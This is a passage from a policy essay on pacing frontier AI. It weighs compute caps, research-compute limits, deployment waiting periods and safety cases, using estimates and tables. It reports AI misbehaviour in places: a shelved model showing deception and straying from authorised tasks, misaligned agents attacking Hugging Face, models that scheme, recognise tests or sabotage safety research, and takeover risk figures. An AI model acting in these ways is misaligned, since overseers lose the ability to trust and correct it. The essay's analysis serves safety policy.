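Two other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold a year. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model design. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and frontier companies have private methods and data.

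#### Whether the gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to reproduce the historical gains by removing improvements from a small modern language model, one at a time and then together. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

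They found a likely explanation in how the gains change with size. Around 2017, developers began to replace LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, with transformers, which can compare many tokens at once. For an easy target, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, but for a harder one it needed 29 times less. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, this trend accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data adds 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold:

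352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That is about 2.1-fold a year. The figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a fixed limit on computing power loses its effect more slowly than the historical figures suggest. Part of the past gain from better algorithms came from developers moving to larger runs, where the new methods worked better, and a limit stops that growth. Developers would also find such methods harder to discover, because in small experiments they may appear to help little or even to hurt performance. A regulator who kept lowering the limit at the historical rate would then be reducing the capability developers could reach rather than holding it constant.

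Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this correction is small for the figures that AI companies use internally. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so growth in compute can explain little of the measured gain. This is consistent with the experiments, which cover a period when training runs grew enormously. A regulator would therefore learn more from companies' recent measurements than from the history, and Davidson asks companies to publish those measurements.

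The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What the limit admits after two years, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
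| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 8.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

None of these estimates covers 2026, when AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. If algorithms now improve twice as fast as in the 2024 estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 4 months, and a fixed limit allows 64 times as much effective compute after two years. OpenAI's recent drop in pre-training loss doesn't establish how fast algorithms are improving. gw attributes the drop partly to larger training runs, and outsiders would need to know the compute used for each model to separate that effect from better algorithms.

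#### The falling cost of using AI

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure describes what users pay to run a model, not the compute that developers need to train one. A developer can even use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model for much longer than usual. A regulator who mistook the 13-fold figure for training efficiency would cut a compute limit of 10<sup>26</sup> to about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two years, about 20 times lower than the 8-month halving time implies.

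### Lowering the limit

The obvious reply to erosion is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If e(t) is the gain in efficiency since the rule began, and A(t) is the certifiable level in effective compute at the original efficiency, the limit in FLOP should be

L(t) = A(t) ÷ e(t)

A fixed limit on computing power for training makes sense only if assurance improves as fast as algorithms do. If assurance doesn't improve at all, the limit has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Older models could stay in use, because lowering the limit on new training holds capability at its previous level.

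Since nobody can predict e(t) well, the regulator would have to keep measuring it. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether their capability scale could give early warning of a change in pace. In simulations it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where the pace hadn't changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, which seems right, since automatic cuts to the limit would often restrict developers because of noise in the data.

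A limit also becomes harder to enforce as it falls. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so at 40% of full speed they would complete about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in six months. A limit that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would fall to that level in under seven years at the 2024 rate, and in about four years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. By then a small company could exceed the limit with equipment that already exists, and newer chips would make this easier.

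A limit on pre-training loss, as Pachocki suggests, would avoid some of this erosion, because better algorithms and data lower the loss too. But loss is easier to manipulate than compute. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives every Z zero probability. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

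### Restricting research on algorithms

Governments could instead try to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They want the prohibitions to be as narrow as possible, and point to experience with restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The effect of scale gives this plan some support, because it suggests that researchers without large computers would struggle to find the most valuable methods. But if most recent gains came from data, as Patel and Han's result suggests, a ban on new model designs would miss most of the progress, and a wider ban would have to cover ordinary work such as cleaning up text.

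Without such a restriction, a cap on models lets unused progress build up. Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals could steal this progress, or that a company could use it to catch up very quickly once the cap was relaxed or the company chose to break the rules. A falling compute limit has the same problem. If the limit has dropped from 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a company that ignores it and trains at the old level immediately gets a model with eight times the permitted effective compute. Each further cut increases the temptation to break the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favour limits, because the benefit of the extra time can outweigh the harm from faster progress later.

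### Limiting the share of compute spent on capability research

Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would limit both. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record what it uses its chips for, sort the work into categories, and publish each category's share of compute after an outside audit. The company would then move compute from capability research to safety work and serving customers. In their example, the share spent on capability research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share spent serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

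Larsen and Dean's category includes any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This is meant to stop companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety work, but it could discourage useful safety work that happens to make models better. They admit that the category has no precise definition and many edge cases.

They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, by roughly a year. Other measures the group has modelled would cause much shorter delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities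 by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. All these figures come from the group's model and are very uncertain, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact delays.

A simpler calculation also suggests a large effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

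(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If a company cuts research compute from 64% to 15% of its total and keeps the same labour, its speed becomes

(15 ÷ 64)<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 0.52

of what it was. The true slowdown would probably be greater, because the company would also have less compute for training and for running AI researchers. Tadepalli argues that research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration too. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a reason to buy more compute for them. Allowing for this reduces the part of the acceleration due to AI from METR's 80% to less than half.

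A percentage cap has less effect as companies grow. If a company's total compute doubled every year, 15% of it would exceed the original research budget after just over two years. A constant share also gains most of its time while capabilities are still fairly low, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from August. The group would rather have the extra time later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends limits on research compute that change over time. Another option is to add a waiting period. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate research caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since a cap slows progress at once and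 a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the compute for safety has to come from capability research. In Gan's economic model, a company that diverts compute from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic assumption. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. But these results depend on how much safety researchers can achieve with extra compute, which nobody has measured well. If they mainly need time, slowing capability research is worth more than the model implies.

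A cap on research compute does not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. Lifland prefers it for now to rules that block models without adequate safeguards, and expects those rules to involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. However, a research cap slows the growth of C(t) without setting a ceiling, so a company could obey it and still train a system above A(t). Larsen and Dean themselves think a year's delay would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to establish a more durable policy.

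## Raising the limit as assurance improves

A cap on research compute slows progress whether or not safety work is going well, but a cap at the certifiable level should rise and fall with the evidence about safety. AI companies already apply rules of roughly this kind to their own models. In autumn 2026, people who wanted to slow AI down disagreed about whether governments should build on those rules or start with simpler limits on time and compute.

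### If-then rules at AI companies

An if-then rule sets a capability threshold, lists the safeguards a developer needs once a model reaches it, and requires the developer to stop if any are missing. A company may have several thresholds for one hazard. If they are k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub> and so on in rising order, the cap is

the lowest k<sub>i</sub> whose safeguards are not yet in place

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks, for example, are High and Critical. A company with the safeguards for High but not for Critical may build models up to just below Critical. When it completes the missing safeguards, its limit rises to the next threshold or, if there is none, no longer applies.

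In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it knew whether its upcoming model Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company decided on the 7th that Astra might be. It already required automated monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this monitoring to all of the model's tool use and required its strictest security. Many research jobs had to wait until staff had moved them to safer environments. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment.

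Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar rules. Anthropic's thresholds include help with known biological and chemical weapons, help with novel ones, and automated AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and plans safeguards for each. All three companies choose their own thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the policy. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a company raised its limit because its safeguards improved or because it relaxed its standard.

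A company can also hold a model back because of how it behaves. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. This is good evidence that a company's own standard can lead it to shelve a release. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would obey a cap on training, because OpenAI had already built the model.

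The day that news came out, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

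By November OpenAI was also sorting its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment for release. With separate requirements for each stage, a model can be safe enough to study in isolation before anyone can certify it for use by staff or customers.

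### Amodei's two essays

In September, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

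Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three parts:

- Each company gives evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
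- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Two months later, it was still unclear what companies would have to do differently. Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. Leicht likes the general idea of going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when they are not, but warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one.

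*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The part closest to a cap at the certifiable level, which Lifland quotes, would stop companies from training or deploying a model past a set capability threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. This limit could keep rising as long as safety kept up.

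### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

The speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version after training each model that advances the frontier.

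Research continues during the wait, but with an older model. How much this slows progress depends on how quickly models are becoming more useful to researchers. Suppose research speed is proportional to the speed-up AI provides, and that this speed-up doubles every d months. With a wait of w months, researchers have to use a model from w months ago, so at first their speed falls to

2<sup>−w/d</sup>

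of what it would have been. This gives the following initial slowdowns:

| Wait | If AI's speed-up doubles every 12 months | If it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 15% |
| 60 days | 11% | 50% |
| 9 months | 41% | 96% |

The largest figures would soon shrink, because slower research also reduces the gap between old and new models. But the pattern is useful for a safety rule, since a wait has little effect while progress is slow and a strong effect if progress becomes very fast. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept such a rule, because it will hardly affect anyone if they are right.

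In more detailed models, the waits Amodei proposes cause modest delays. Lifland assumed that a wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement to an AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
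|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model has its own wait. Each wait still adds less than its full length to the delay, because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similarity isn't independent evidence that they are right.

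In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar verdict with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from loss of control, and all progress stops during each wait, 14-day waits gain

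6 × 14 = 84 days

This is more generous than Gould and Bostock's 37 days because it assumes that all progress stops. Häggström also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait even without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

#### How a wait could work

A waiting period needs a clear starting point, because developers save many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait when the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights. Until the wait ends, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear in large groups of agents, take longer to find.

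The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule also stopped training, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate for later use. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had a corrected one.

A fixed wait gives testers time, but after 60 days the company can use the model even if the tests were inconclusive. Like a cap on research compute, the rule therefore slows the growth of C(t) but does not keep it below A(t). Letting an agency extend the wait helps only if the agency has a standard for deciding when to end it.

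In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give society more time to respond. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or align its successor with itself. Auditors would have to decide which activities counted as AI research. The group would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if companies could exploit them.

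*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding back only the public release widens the gap between the models a company uses and those the public can see. It tentatively advises against delaying release unless development and internal use slow down too. A company may still be right to hold back a model that fails safety tests, but doing so protects less if its own researchers keep using the model.

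### Safety cases or simpler limits first

Under safety-case-based pacing, a developer may go ahead once independent assessors accept its argument that doing so is safe enough. Of the current proposals, this is the closest to a cap at the certifiable level. In August, the AI Futures Project called one version its best guess at the ideal regime. In that version, several assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a maximum.

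The group's example shows how much risk an "ideal" regime might still allow. It assumes that progress at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that safety cases could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that allows each about 1% a month. If each of them ran that risk for 18 months, the total would be

1 − 0.99<sup>3 × 18</sup> ≈ 42%

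The AI Futures Project calls this threshold enormously high and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion limit in aviation. If takeoff lasted longer than 18 months, the monthly limit would have to be lower to keep the total near 40%. Assessors would also have to rely mostly on judgement to estimate a 1% monthly chance, because there is no record of past takeovers.

The group favoured safety cases because they reward a company for reducing risk, not just for slowing down. A company could reduce risk by choosing a safer but less efficient type of model, paying for better monitoring, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. It could go faster if it had strong evidence. Unlike a constant limit on research compute, safety cases could also put more of the slowdown late in the process.

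#### The case against starting with safety cases

Westover (2026) set out the opposing view in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog in November. One objection is that a rule blocking dangerous deployments ignores other dangers. For example, someone could steal a company's algorithms and build a dangerous model elsewhere, even if the company never built one. Approval rules might also act too late. Westover compares them to planning to brake only near a cliff, even though the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

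The objection about evidence is more fundamental. According to Westover, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover therefore expects dangerous work to win approval through safety cases.

Unclear standards would make it easier for regulators to favour some companies. Rivals would find a promise to stop later hard to believe, whereas a company or country that slows down now shows that it is serious. If a model's bad behaviour in a hacking test could halt development, companies would have less reason to run such tests. Westover also lists the risk that safety cases could stop development for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary get ahead.

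Westover would start with a temporary domestic rule. It might ban the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or of any model made after January 2026. It might also limit research compute to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, or to zero. A limit tied to the 2026 level would not grow with a company, unlike the constant 15% share that Larsen and Dean modelled. Meanwhile, people would improve security, alignment and the science of risk assessment.

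#### Replies

Westover's objection about deployment is strongest against a rule that covers only deployment. OpenAI's proposal would apply during reinforcement learning, and Amodei's would cover training and internal use, so both could take effect before deployment. Neither would automatically account for stolen algorithms, though assessors could make good security a condition of approval.

Westover is mostly right about current methods, as METR's October review of Anthropic's alignment case showed. Under a genuine safety case, weak evidence should lead to refusal, but Westover predicts that assessors under pressure will approve what they should refuse. The worry about stopping for too long assumes that they will resist that pressure. Both dangers are real. Assessors who are likely to give in need more independence, but a rule that is too strict needs a different safety standard.

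According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block internal deployment than move compute away from research. He favors such blocking mostly as part of a system based on risk assessment. elifland thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, because leaving the decision to the companies would be worse.

The AI Futures Project had changed its position less than the title of Westover's post suggests. In its August plan, it already recommended starting with the simplest measures and moving gradually to better ones that are harder to carry out. It also warned that companies would put pressure on assessors and that a government could use safety cases against companies it disliked. In November, Westover still supported risk assessment as one input to decisions about pace. The main remaining dispute is whether assessors can be trusted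 with the decision now.

Simple limits seem like the better place to start, because auditors can check a model's age or a company's use of chips more easily than the company's argument about alignment. Auditors would still have to use some judgement about what counts as capability research. But a model's age does not show whether a more capable model would be safe. A government would eventually need the kind of evidence that goes into a safety case to have a good reason to raise such a limit.

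### What raises the certifiable level

Extra time helps only if researchers can learn something useful in it. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive, cheat or act coherently enough for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Current models do show such behaviour, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the danger.

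On this view, A(t) depends partly on C(t), since researchers need fairly capable models to learn how to certify the next ones. This supports raising the cap in small steps rather than halting permanently at a low level. But what researchers learn from one model helps only if it applies to the next, and a model that is better at recognising tests may make an old method useless.

Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the same for future ones without arguing for it. Success with current safeguards is weak evidence about future systems, because much of the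 assurance still rests on what the models can't do.

#### Better tests and more tests

A short calculation shows why the quality of the evidence matters more than the quantity. Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the standard allows 1%. A safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous one passes with probability q. After n independent passes, the chance that the model is dangerous is

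0.2q<sup>n</sup> ÷ (0.2q<sup>n</sup> + 0.8)

Suppose assessors initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, safe models always pass, and the tests are independent. If a dangerous model passes 90% of the time, perhaps because it usually recognises the test, the assessors need 31 passes to bring the probability of danger below 1%. If it passes only half the time, they need five. Real tests tend to share weaknesses, so even 31 passes could leave the probability far above 1%. Extra time and compute therefore raise the certifiable capability level, A(t), much more when used to develop tests that dangerous models fail than when used to repeat tests they can pass.

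#### Compute for safety work

Some assurance methods use a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it monitors. Safety researchers also need compute to train and test experimental models, and companies have a commercial reason to use it to improve capabilities instead.

The AI Futures Project suggested that governments require companies to spend a minimum share on safety research, starting at about 5% and later rising to perhaps 25%. Companies would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, to stop them from using this share for capability research. A company that cheated would pay for research that its rivals could use for free. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to frontier models.

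In Gan's economic model, a company can take the extra compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each one. But it also exposes people to the risk at each level for longer and makes customers wait longer for better models. The company should take the compute from customers if they would gain a great deal from reaching the end of this period, and draw on capability research as well if they would gain less.

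The model's two main results, a fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and one from 25% to 14%, look different in percentage points but describe almost the same improvement. The chance of catastrophe, p, is related to the total hazard over the period, H, by

p = 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>

Safety research therefore roughly halves the hazard H, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the high-risk case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the low-risk case. The chance of catastrophe in the high-risk case is still about even.

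Gan also finds that, among rules with a constant share, a company loses little by committing compute before it knows how productive safety research will be. The exception is safety work that also advances capability, because it brings the dangerous systems closer. This exception matters in practice because the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work.

#### Help from stronger models

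More capable models could speed up safety research as well as capability research. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that works, each increase in capability could help provide the assurance the next one needs, and A(t) could rise much faster than it would with human researchers alone.

A misaligned model might sabotage the research meant to detect it. Before relying on a model's safety work, a developer has to certify the model for that job or check the work some other way. People or simple software can easily check some of this work, such as a mathematical proof or a fix for a known security flaw. An argument that a new model has good intentions is much harder to check, and this is the part of a safety case where developers most need help.

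## Whether such a limit amounts to a halt

One objection to the cap is that it could amount to a halt, even though it is presented as a middle position. If present methods can't certify today's frontier models, the cap would forbid more capable ones and might force companies to withdraw the current ones.

The premise has good support. METR found Anthropic's published argument far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and Westover doubts that anyone could make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model. Evidence can also get worse as capability rises. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model's system card describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor its written reasoning, which is one of the methods for certifying a model.

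Whether a halt follows depends on how strict the safety standard S is.

### Where four standards put the cap

The strictest standard is mathematical proof or aviation-grade reliability. No large language model meets it, so a cap based on it would rule out every chatbot, including models several years old. Small networks with precisely defined jobs might pass. Such a cap would be stricter than most proposals for a halt. Scher and colleagues at MIRI, for example, want to stop progress towards superintelligence but would let people keep using current AI applications.

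A second standard accepts a system only if tests show that it can't do the harmful thing. For severe cyberattacks, OpenAI's ratings put that cap roughly between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated Sol and earlier models High, one level below Critical, and it rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. Consistent with these ratings, both Astra models broke into a simulated network that Sol failed to break into. Under this cap, OpenAI would have to withdraw both Astra models, its two most capable.

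Even that result depends on how the standard defines the harm. A model with a High rating needs safeguards before release, so a standard that forbade any serious help with hacking would rule out Sol too. OpenAI's policy is looser than either version. A Critical rating triggers further safeguards, including some during development, and the company may go ahead once they are in place. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI paused Astra in August and released it about a month later.

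Under a third standard, assessors weigh a model's limits, its safeguards and the evidence about its alignment, and approve it if they judge the overall risk to be low. OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect approved their released models this way. But METR agreed with Anthropic's low risk rating mainly because of what the models couldn't do, a reason that applies less to stronger models. The cap would therefore probably fall at or slightly above the current frontier, and its exact level would depend on who judged the risk.

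The last option is to set a separate standard for each hazard. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already assesses biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement separately. It includes tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but only for the High level in self-improvement. A regulator could require proof that a model cannot help create novel biological weapons, which may still be possible to provide, and strong safeguards against its use for hacking. A model like Astra could then stay in use behind filters and customer checks, though nobody could publish its weights. A more capable successor would have to wait for better evidence about misalignment, regardless of its results in the biology assessment.

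| Standard | Where the cap would fall in December 2026 | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or aviation-grade reliability | Below every large language model | Withdraw them all |
| Tests showing inability, applied to Critical-level hacking | Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Withdraw the Astra models and build nothing stronger |
| Low risk on balance | At or slightly above the best released models | Continue in small steps, or wait |
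| A separate standard for each hazard | Around current models with safeguards, and lower for published weights | Keep serving them, and improve the evidence on misalignment before going further |

These placements are estimates, since nobody has applied the standards formally. They still show that the objection succeeds against the first two standards. It succeeds against the other two only if the evidence fails to improve. People who defend the cap as a middle position therefore have to say which standard they mean and accept that the standard involves some judgement.

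### What a 1% monthly limit concedes

The August illustration by the AI Futures Project puts a number on "low risk on balance": about a 1% chance of takeover a month for each of three companies, or roughly 40% over 18 months. The group chose that total as what the United States might achieve alone, without adequate regulation in China and without giving up the American lead. Spread over the same 54 company-months, the 75% risk of development at full speed would be

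1 − (1 − 0.75)<sup>1/54</sup> ≈ 2.5%

a month for each company. The limit would therefore remove about 60% of the monthly risk.

Aviation allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the AI limit is

0.01 ÷ 730 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour

which is about 14,000 times higher. However, the aviation target covers one kind of failure in one aircraft. If an aircraft has 100 such failure conditions and 10,000 airliners are in the air at once, the fleet's total allowance is

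10<sup>−9</sup> × 100 × 10,000 = 10<sup>−3</sup> per hour

Aviation's limit allows catastrophes more often than the AI limit does, but each one is far smaller. If every aircraft carried 200 people, the limit would allow about 150 expected deaths a month across the fleet. If an AI takeover killed a tenth of the world's people, a combined 3% monthly risk from three companies would mean 24 million expected deaths a month.

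The AI Futures Project doesn't present 1% as an acceptable risk. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. Aviation regulators first decide how much harm to tolerate and then refuse designs that can't meet that target, whereas the target here is whatever a country might manage while staying ahead of a rival. The illustration avoids a halt only because S is set at a value that development can meet, which means accepting a 40% chance of takeover.

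#### Greenblatt's stricter limit

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt asked whether an AI company could show that its total chance of causing an existential catastrophe, over its whole lifetime, was below about 0.25%. At a risk of 1% a month, a company would reach that limit in about a week.

Greenblatt put the chance of success below 20% for a company that builds AI better than top human experts at almost all intellectual work within four years. The company would have to stop the most capable states from stealing the model, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely on that schedule. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against its developers. Even if the evidence about scheming looked very favourable, Greenblatt might still put its probability at around 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would need other arguments that cut the risk by a further factor of

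3 ÷ 0.25 = 12

for example by showing that its monitoring would contain a model that was scheming.

Earlier AI systems could speed up this work. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add about six years of progress. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a safety case themselves, at least to show that they wouldn't sabotage the research.

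Greenblatt expected most companies to carry on even if they failed to make the case, because a pause long enough to complete it would probably last many years and ruin a company that paused alone. A limit of 5% would be easier to meet, though it would still seem to require security against the most capable states. If Greenblatt is right, a binding limit of 0.25% would amount to a halt for years, and a voluntary one would change little.

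### What a halt would stop

A "halt" can mean a ban on new frontier training, on releasing new models, on research into better ones, or on using existing models.

| Rule | New frontier training | Capability research | Release of new models | Use of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release only | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Cap at today's frontier | Stops above the cap | Continues | Continues below the cap | Continues |
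| AI Futures Project's temporary pause | Stops | Mostly stops | Continues for models already trained | Continues |
| MIRI authors' agreement | Stops above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Restricted | Continues for permitted models | Continues |
| Cap set by mathematical proof | Stops for large language models | Continues | Stops for large language models | Stops for large language models |

Under most of these rules, customers would notice little at first, because companies could keep selling access to their models and other businesses could keep finding uses for them. Even the investor Geoff Ralston, who pleads with AI developers to stop in *Stop!* (2026), would have them continue with specialised systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars. Ralston mainly opposes AI that rapidly improves itself and would allow developers to build it only with clear evidence of safety, which is close to a cap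 at the certifiable level with a strict standard.

Safety work could also continue under a cap, and might grow. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that moves computing power away from capability research. The share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, and the share for filters that guard against misuse rises by the same amount.

The AI Futures Project's temporary pause would hinder safety research more than a cap would. To make the rule easy to enforce, the government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. That would end frontier training, but also safety experiments that need the companies' chips. The group would like to allow those experiments, but an exemption would require auditors to tell safety research from capability research. The pause also wouldn't stop all capability progress, because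 companies could generate training data in advance and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

### Who wants to stop, and until when

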